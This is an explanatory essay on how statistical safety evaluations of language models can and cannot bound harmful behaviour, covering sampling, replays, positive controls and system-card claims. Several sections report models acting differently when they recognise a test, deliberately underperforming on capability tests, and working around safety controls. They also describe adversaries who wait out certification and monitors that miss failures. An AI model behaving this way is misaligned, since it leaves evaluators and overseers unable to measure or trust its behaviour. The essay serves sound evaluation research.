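A forecast or an estimate can be too high or too low, so a safety claim ideally rests on a bound. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate lower bounds on the chance that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. They can compute the exact probability of any particular answer from the model's probabilities for each successive piece of text. The true probability of a harmful answer is at least the sum of the probabilities of the harmful answers found so far, because any others can only add to it. Unlike a confidence interval, this bound does not depend on the luck of a random sample.

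For one prompt, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was about one in 2.4 million. With the same amount of computing, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 5.2%, with 95% confidence. The true probability could be anywhere between the two, and the upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower.

How such a bound affects a decision depends on how much risk is acceptable. A regulator might, for example, tolerate at most one harmful answer per 10,000 attempts at a given prompt.

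| Result | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|
| Lower bound of 1 in 1,000 | The model fails the standard |
| Lower bound of 1 in 2.4 million | Nothing yet |
| Upper bound of 5.2% | Nothing yet |
| Upper bound of 1 in 100,000 | The model meets the standard for this prompt |

A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous if it is high enough, but it cannot show that the model is safe. It starts at zero for every model and rises only as the evaluator finds harmful answers, so a low figure may mean that the model is safe or that she has not looked hard enough. To show safety she needs an upper bound, which has to account for all the answers she has not seen. Random sampling can provide one, but lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers to a single prompt, none of them harmful.

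Even a mathematically proven lower bound depends on what counts as harmful. In three of their four experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained any term from a short list. This rule would raise the bound when an answer used a listed term harmlessly, and it would miss harmful answers that used none of the terms.

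## Does the result hold for the questions people will really ask?

Every bound and forecast described so far applies to questions drawn in one particular way, but users choose their questions differently. As Kaur points out, a test without failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the two sets of questions. All the failures could be in an area that users constantly ask about but that is almost never sampled in the test.

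Suppose 99.9% of the questions in an evaluator's sampling frame are about gears and 0.1% are about tyres, but 90% of users' questions are about tyres. The model refuses every question about gears and answers every question about tyres. A random test of 520 questions has a 59% chance of containing none about tyres. If it contains none, the model passes every question, and the evaluator reports an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the frame, where the true failure rate is 0.1%, but the model fails on 90% of the questions users ask.

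To carry a bound over from the test to real use, the evaluator needs to know how badly the test underrepresents what people ask. Let $Q(x)$ be topic $x$'s share of the test's questions, $P(x)$ its share of users' questions, and $f(x)$ the model's failure rate on it. Then

$$\sum_x P(x)f(x) \;\le\; \max_x \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \times \sum_x Q(x)f(x)$$

The left side is the failure rate in use, and the last sum is the failure rate in the test. Tyres are 900 times as common in use as in the frame, so the bound rises from 0.57% to 517%, which is above 100% and therefore sets no limit. If tyres made up 45% of the frame, the largest ratio would be 2 and the bound in use would be 1.15%. The formula assumes that users' questions on each topic resemble the test's, and that the model responds to a question the same way in both settings.

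### Benchmarks and ordinary queries

Kaur measured how closely two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble what people type to chatbots. Kaur compared them with 9,089 opening messages drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure compared words and word pairs, giving more weight to rare ones. The other used a neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together.

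On the first measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. On the second, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. On separate measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so good results on both would not show that either represents real use.

These figures compare texts, not failure rates. Part of the gap probably also reflects how varied ordinary chat is, since a request for a recipe has little in common with a question about spreadsheets. More importantly, Kaur cautions that ordinary traffic is not misuse traffic, so a set of harmful requests could be far from everyday chat and still close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no public collection of real attacks large enough to check this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the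 existing benchmarks.

### Replaying real conversations

For ordinary use, developers can get much closer to the real distribution of questions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method they tested at OpenAI. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is their forecast of how often the new model will reply badly once released. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

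The replays gave much better forecasts than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories. In the worst case, the true rate was 21 times the forecast.

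Outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's records. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Like the forecasts from extreme-value theory, both versions assume that people will keep asking the same sorts of question. But a more capable model may attract new uses, and its safeguards may also change. BioTIER's scores changed within weeks.

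Williams and colleagues warn that replays will usually miss very rare failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Why there is no public sample of misuse

Serious misuse is probably rare enough to cause the same problem. If one message in 100,000 were a serious attempt, Kaur's 9,089 queries would have about a 9% chance of including one. A larger sample would help, but developers hold the records and have to protect their users' privacy.

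Consent also skews the samples that do exist, because someone planning a crime has good reason to keep their chats out of them. WildChat's users explicitly agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's study left out temporary chats and people who had not allowed the company to use their data.

Even with complete records, researchers could not easily label the attempts by intent, because a doctor and a poisoner may type the same question. Publishing the collection would also spread the dangerous questions, along with any wording that had worked. Developers could then train on it, so it would soon stop being an independent test.

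### One person who needs one answer

A determined user reads each reply before deciding what to ask next, whereas sampling theory treats questions as draws from a fixed distribution. Even a perfect sample of past misuse would therefore not describe such a user.

Suppose a model refuses every request on 99 of 100 topics and answers every request on the last one. Its pass rate on random requests is 99%. If help with any of the topics would serve someone's purpose, they can try one topic after another and will find the gap after at most 99 refusals. They can then get an answer to every request on that topic and tell others about it. The damage depends on the worst topic, and the average over topics determines roughly how long that topic takes to find.

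Failures scattered at random also help such a person, because the chance of at least one useful answer grows with every attempt. An evaluator worried about such users should therefore estimate how likely a persistent person is to get what they need within a realistic number of attempts. One answer is seldom enough for a whole project, but a capable person may be stuck on only one step, in which case the pass rate on all the others is irrelevant.

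### Adversaries who wait for the test to end

An adversary can also wait until the test is over before acting. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm this allows. The adversary in the paper is an outsider who can interfere with the information that an AI agent or robot receives, can see when the evaluator certifies the system as safe, and keeps access afterwards. The certificate is permanent, and nobody checks the system again.

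The proof is short. Before certification, the idle adversary leaves no trace, so the system looks exactly like one that nobody is attacking. Any test that certifies unattacked systems with probability $1-\gamma$ must certify this one equally often. Suppose the system then runs $H$ more times, with a failure rate of $v$ under attack and $p$ otherwise. The expected number of extra failures is at least

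$$H(v-p)(1-\gamma)$$

With 1,000 further runs, failure rates of 50% and 1%, and a 95% chance of certification, the formula gives about 466 extra failures. It doesn't include the size of the test, so a longer or stricter test doesn't reduce that number if it still certifies unattacked systems just as often.

Continued checking helps because it removes one of the proof's assumptions. In simulated banking tasks, Singh found that a monitor that could shut an agent down reduced security violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 planned tasks. Much of that reduction came from stopping work, since the monitored agents completed only about 12 of the 24 tasks. The violation rate per completed task fell less, from 50% to about 31%.

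The theorem applies less directly to someone who asks a chatbot for dangerous knowledge, because evaluators can play that person during the test, but by definition they cannot observe interference that has not begun. The theorem still applies fully to any approach the evaluators fail to imitate.

### Missing denominators

Singh also looked at how developers report reassuring results. For each of eight developers, the audit looked for a claim of zero or nearly zero dangerous results in documents published between January 2025 and August 2026. Three of the selected claims gave a count:

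| Developer and model | Reported result | What the evaluator counted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Attempts at one task |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Tasks, with 30 attempts at each |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Challenges, with repeated attempts at each |

Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft gave no denominator for their claims, so readers cannot calculate a bound from them. Singh found no suitable document from Mistral. Some of the reported zeros also establish little. The model solved none of Anthropic's four tasks, but even if those were a random sample of similar tasks, the upper bound on the share it could solve would be 53%.

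Singh chose one claim per developer by a fixed rule, so the audit does not measure how common the omission is. The four companies may also give denominators elsewhere. Still, Kaur's preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers found a similar pattern, with only one result giving exact numbers for both the harmful cases and the total.

### Other languages, other wording and longer conversations

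Many safety tests consist of single messages in English. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) sent 199 harmful requests to four open-weight models in English and five Indian languages. Under ordinary conditions, the models refused roughly four percentage points less often in the Indian languages than in English. An AI model translated the requests and native speakers checked only a small sample, so poor translation may explain part of the gap.

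Rewording can matter much more. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, it changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A model may have learned to refuse a familiar phrasing without learning to withhold the information. Kaur therefore recommends reporting how consistently a model responds to different versions of a request, and how much worse it does against kinds of attack not in the original test.

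There is less evidence on long conversations. OpenAI's replays kept everything the user and the earlier model had written, so they did test replies late in a conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. This offers some reassurance about average users but is much weaker evidence about determined ones, because the replayed messages were written in response to a different model and don't show how a user would adapt to the new model's refusals.

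### When a model recognises the test

Even if the test's questions match real use, a model may answer them differently than it would in ordinary use because it recognises the test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models increasingly identify tests and may behave differently in them.

Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The format often made a test obvious, for example when a question looked like part of an exam. Replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real ones. The experiment measured whether the clues were there, but a model may not look for them unless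 asked.

Garg and colleagues added a short note before each request to test whether such knowledge changes behaviour. The table shows the average percentage-point change in refusals compared with no note.

| Content of the note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs replies to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| A safety team reviews the logged replies | +7.1 | +1.8 |
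| A technical tag marks a safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A plain statement that this is a scored safety test | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The requests were identical, so the notes caused the differences. But telling a model about a test is a stronger signal than most tests give. The four models were also fairly small, and the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in the two that offered it.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied Qwen3-32B, which sometimes suggested on its own that it was being tested. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its written reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it suggested a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it suggested a test of its safety. These are correlations from 55 prompts that the researchers chose because they often led the model to mention tests. Blatantly dangerous prompts may both look like tests and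 draw refusals, which would make the effect of suspecting a test seem larger than it is.

Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when no real consequences seem likely. In a capability test, a model could also give wrong answers on purpose, and those answers would count as passes.

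An evaluator cannot rule any of this out by searching the model's reasoning for words like "test". Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a harmless programming habit more often in test-like settings. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning, the gap between settings was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

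### Hard questions and positive controls

Defenders of expert-written tests can reply that the tests were never meant to be representative. Most of what people ask is harmless, so nearly all the questions in a random sample would give the same results whether or not the model was dangerous. A few hard questions can be more informative if dangerous models answer them and harmless ones don't.

Difficulty alone does not give a question this property. OpenAI's challenging prompts were hard for earlier models, yet they predicted the direction of change little better than a coin toss. To find out whether questions separate dangerous models from harmless ones, an evaluator needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous ability. Ideally she also has a comparison model known to lack it. Suppose she writes 30 hard questions about rebuilding wrecked bicycles, and the new model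 answers only two correctly. What she can conclude depends on how the other two models did:

| Model known to have the ability | Model known to lack it | What the new model's score of 2 suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 2 of 30 | It probably lacks the ability |
| 3 of 30 | 2 of 30 | Very little, because the questions do not detect the ability |
| 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 | Something else is wrong, such as refusals or deliberate errors |

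Without the controls, she would see the same score of 2 in all three cases and might report it as reassuring each time.

Software testers use the same safeguard. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark for programs that let AI models work as coding agents, includes a check that a program's file-reading tool does not reveal files outside a permitted folder. A tool that cannot read anything would pass, so the testers also check that it can open an ordinary file, and they count the pass as a failure if it can't.

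With a control, an evaluator can also calculate how much repeating a test adds. The red-teaming campaign described earlier has success rates of 90% against unsafe models and 10% against acceptable ones, so if it finds nothing, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. A second independent campaign that finds nothing raises the factor to 81. If the success rate against acceptable models were 85%, five independent campaigns that found nothing would give a factor of only 7.6. Kaur notes that the success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure than the rate against unsafe ones, but that a cautious upper limit is enough. If the rate against acceptable models is at most 40%, one campaign that finds nothing still gives a factor of at least six.

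These numbers apply only if the control resembles the model under test. A developer might create a control by training a model on dangerous material or by removing its safeguards. Such a control may answer plainly where the model under test would refuse, which would make the 90% too high. By trying the questions on several controls with different training, an evaluator can at least see how much the detection rate depends on which control she chooses.

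## When can a pass rate support a claim about the whole domain?

Controls can show that a set of questions detects a dangerous ability. How far the result reaches beyond those questions depends on what the evaluator claims. Suppose she has a bank of 5,000 questions about bicycle repair, draws 520 at random, and the model passes them all. She could make any of these claims, from weakest to strongest:

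| Subject of the claim | Example | What the claim needs beyond the one above it |
|---|---|---|
| The questions asked | The model passed all 520 | Correct grading, and a record of the model's version, safeguards and settings |
| The sampling frame | With 95% confidence, it would fail on at most 0.57% of the bank | Random selection, enough questions, an allowance for related ones, and no training on them |
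| The domain | It would rarely fail on any question about bicycle repair | Evidence that the bank represents the subject and that the model treats other wording the same way |

A claim about the questions holds even if experts picked every one by hand, as they did for SecureBio's BioTIER.

Asking more questions from the bank cannot justify a claim about the domain. If the bank represents a share $c$ of the domain, and the model fails on at most a share $u$ of the bank, its failure rate across the domain could be as high as

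$$cu + (1-c)$$

because it might fail on everything the bank leaves out. If the bank represents 80% of the domain, the evaluator's 520 passes give a limit of 20.5%. If she asked all 5,000 questions and the model passed every one, the limit would still be 20%. To lower it to 1% with her 520 passes, she would have to show that the bank represents at least 99.6% of the domain.

### How many prompts each claim needs

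Kaur calculated how many prompts a test without failures must include before a developer can make claims of different strengths. In three of the table's rows, the evaluator tests whether the model fails at the rate at the top of the column or at half that rate.

| What the evaluator can claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the failure rate | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
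| The odds of the lower rate have doubled | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the higher rate would pass the whole test less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of the lower rate have risen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of the lower rate have risen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses 100,000 independent prompts as an illustrative limit on what is feasible. Within that limit, an evaluator can make every claim in the first three columns, but at 1 in 100,000 can state only an upper bound.

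The row she needs depends on how bad each mistake would be and on her starting odds. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and she starts with even odds, she needs the hundredfold row. If she instead starts out thinking the higher rate is three times as likely as the lower, she needs a 300-fold change, which takes 1,133 prompts in the first column.

Choosing the column matters more. In the first column, the "acceptable" model still fails once in 200 prompts. That may be tolerable for rude replies but hardly for help with a weapon. An evaluator who picks that column because she can run only 915 prompts will get strong evidence for a failure rate that nobody should accept. The table also applies only to the sampling frame.

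### The entries that developers leave blank

Kaur also proposes a 22-entry reporting template that a developer would complete for every model and every category of harm. It includes exact counts of prompts and failures, the upper bound, the strongest claim in the table that the test supports, and how closely the prompts resemble each kind of real use. Developers already have most of this information but seldom report three of the entries.

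The first is how often the same procedure gets dangerous help from a positive control. Developers may be reluctant to publish a low rate because it would also weaken their earlier reassuring results.

Developers also leave out the correlation between related prompts. Kaur's template accepts a cautious upper limit when nobody can estimate the correlation, so a developer with a clean result still has a value to report. But the template defines $m$ as the number of answers per prompt, then uses it in the formula for effective sample size, where Kaur's text defines $m$ as the number of prompts in a related group. A developer who takes one answer to each of 520 prompts and follows the template literally will report an effective sample size of 520, even if all the prompts come from 52 prompt templates.

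The last entry concerns whether the failure is probably too rare for any feasible test. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot double the odds of the lower rate if the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000. A developer who suspects that a failure is rarer than this should say that the test cannot certify the model and name the other evidence it relies on. Kaur does not assert that the failure rate for any category of weapon is below this limit, because the true rates are contested and largely unmeasured.

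### What published standards ask about coverage

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, drawn up after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. For full marks, a developer must say which kind of attacker and which ability each test concerns, and state any major limit on the test's relevance. It must also give the number of questions and, if it used only part of a longer test, explain how it chose that part. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell whether a score describes the whole test or only the questions asked.

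Under another criterion, a developer should report which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. The imaginary developer adds that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most misuse would not involve. Readers can then see how the developer infers ability from the score and where that inference is weak.

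STREAM grades how developers report a test and leaves readers to judge the test's quality, so a poor test can get full marks if its developer describes it honestly. None of its 28 criteria covers how much of the domain the questions represent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent releases with STREAM and found that disclosure was still limited in some areas.

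In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026), the research organisation GovAI recommends that developers use shared benchmarks and report results separately for each category of biological risk, along with how often their safeguards block harmless requests. Reporting by category could expose a gap like BioTIER's failing theme if the categories are narrow enough.

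GovAI also wants separate results for each way a developer offers a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, so a refusal rate measured on Fable would be a poor guide to Mythos.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measures what people can do with a model's help. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Before the study begins, the researchers have to specify who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack they will examine, how much harm an attack must aim to cause, and how large an improvement counts as material.

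In the main trial, more than 500 non-experts wrote attack plans. Some used only public tools, and others also had a model that had not yet been released. Experts scored the plans without knowing which writers had the model. An improvement counted as material if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan.

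| Field | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological results show why a high score for instruction is not enough to determine uplift. Gupta and colleagues report that the developer strengthened the model's safeguards after the trial and that the model no longer crossed the threshold when retested.

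Each "no" is narrow. Participants in each field worked on a single scenario with a fixed agent and target, so the biological result strictly applies only to that scenario. Each group had about 45 people, and a real but moderate effect could easily miss such a demanding threshold. The framework makes these limits easy to see by stating the scope in advance, but a developer who reports "no biological uplift" would still be claiming far more than the trial tested.

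NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has started an international working group on this problem with Concordia AI. One of the group's tasks is to distinguish what test results establish about the capabilities tested from the conclusions they support about biological risk.

### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

Developers sometimes combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024 Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described several forms this argument can take for AI systems. The simplest is the inability argument, that a model is safe because it could not do the harmful thing even if it tried or someone asked it to.

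It is much easier to prove that a model can enable a person to cause harm than to prove that it can't. An evaluator can prove the danger with one route to harm on which the model supplies everything the person lacks. To rule it out, the evaluator has to show that every route contains at least one step the person cannot complete even with the model's help, so a single overlooked route can defeat the argument.

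The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of findings. Suppose the bicycle evaluator finds a blocked step on each of her eight routes for repairing a wreck, and each finding has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 34%, even if she hasn't missed any routes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states this kind of assumption explicitly in its argument about misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and separately that "Threat modeling is sufficient", in effect, that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could occur. Because these claims are separate, critics can challenge the list of threats without disputing the test results.

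Leading developers have largely stopped relying on the argument that their models can't help with biological misuse. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all say their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and point to safeguards in response.

### A step that every route needs

An evaluator doesn't need to check each route if they all depend on the same step. In the bicycle example, every listed route required a tyre that holds air. If the person can't get help with that step from the model or elsewhere, the evaluator can ignore gears, brakes and everything else. She also has only one finding to get right, so her chance of error falls from 34% to 5%.

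But her argument holds only if every route requires the step, including routes she has not thought of. A person could use a solid rubber tyre, which needs no air, or buy a wheel with the tyre already fitted. Either option is a ninth route that skips the supposedly necessary step.

If she defines the step more broadly, it is more certain to be necessary but harder to test. A rideable bicycle certainly needs wheels that roll, for example, but people can meet that requirement in many ways, and 30 questions about inflatable tyres will not cover them. A necessary step is useful only if it has no substitute and is narrow enough to test thoroughly.

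The best evidence that a step is unavoidable would be a physical constraint that applies to every method. Past attempts are weaker evidence because they show only what people have tried. Experts can look for substitutes, and each search that finds none makes the claim somewhat more credible, especially if the searchers have different training. A new tool may still provide a way around the step.

The evaluator also has to show that the model lacks the ability, and a refusal doesn't show this. When SecureBio tested one model before its release, frequent refusals limited what SecureBio could conclude about the model's performance on a protein-design task. The evaluator needs good prompting, a positive control, and a version of the model without safeguards to argue that the ability is missing.

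### What a recent system card supports

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports how the company tested the models, and it contains a necessary-step argument. Anthropic does not claim inability for known weapons, because it judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make one. For novel weapons, it concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of "functionally replacing rare expert talent", which it calls the limiting factor.

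That claim covers a whole domain. It could be right without a test of every topic in biology, but only if novel weapons always require rare talent and Anthropic's tests can detect when a model provides it. Two automated evaluations, and others that people ran, are relevant to this threshold. Two tasks are a small sample of what a rare expert can do, so the conclusion depends heavily on expert judgement about how well those tasks represent the rest.

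The argument also depends on who the attacker is. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that powerful models could accelerate them. A state that already employs the experts does not need a model to replace them, so the model's failure at this step provides little reassurance about such an attacker.

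The card's executive summary gives its biological conclusions in words, without a failure rate for dangerous requests or a number of questions. Readers cannot calculate an upper bound from it. The statements it does make support claims of different strengths:

| Statement in the summary | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models | A claim about the questions asked |
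| It worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | A claim about monitored use inside Anthropic, as far as the monitoring detects such behaviour |
| It falls short of replacing rare expert talent | A claim about novel weapons, if the step is necessary and the tests measure it |

The 0.01% figure, though unrelated to biology, shows how much clearer a result is when the developer names the set of cases it describes.

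OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-6 Astra, also from September, have similar limits. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from real use and from people playing attackers. The overview gives the sources of these requests, but not how often the model fails in ordinary use. In an update about alignment tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

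### Larger tests or other evidence

There is a good case for larger and better-sampled tests where failures are fairly common. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, a few thousand prompts can support every claim in Kaur's table, and the evaluator can repeat the test whenever the model changes. Human trials take far more work. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to get about 500 participants, and experts then rated each plan at least four times. Kaur also recommends that independent bodies keep some questions secret from developers and that evaluators publish their criteria in advance. Both measures would make the larger tests harder to game.

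For very rare failures, Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Human trials can show whether people use what a model tells them, but a small trial can't rule out a low success rate. If none of 45 participants succeeded at a task, the upper bound on the success rate would still be 6.4%. Trials about weapons also have to stop before anyone carries out a plan, so Gupta and colleagues could measure only what experts thought would happen.

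Access limits can work even when nobody has a complete list of dangers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A filter that broad only has to detect biology, so it can stop a dangerous question on a topic that no taxonomy includes. It also blocks harmless questions from students, doctors and scientists.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had cut biology fallbacks, in which a safeguard passes a request to a weaker model, by about 85% in testing. That figure measures how much less often the safeguard interrupts people, but not how many dangerous requests get past it. A narrower filter has to separate dangerous biology from harmless biology, so evaluators need to know which dangerous topics it misses.

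Monitoring after release works on the questions people actually ask, including new ones. It also gives a developer a chance to stop someone who keeps trying. But a monitor can also miss things, and the developer needs a sample of dangerous conversations to estimate how often it does.

Adding a monitor to a well-tested model may help less than it seems. If the model fails on at most 0.57% of dangerous requests and the monitor misses 10% of those failures, at most 0.057% of the requests get past both. This calculation assumes that the 10% miss rate applies to the requests this model fails on. If the monitor's developer measured that rate on other failures, and the same unusual wording gets past both systems, the limit could still be 0.57%. Kaur leaves open how to combine different kinds of evidence into a single measure of confidence.
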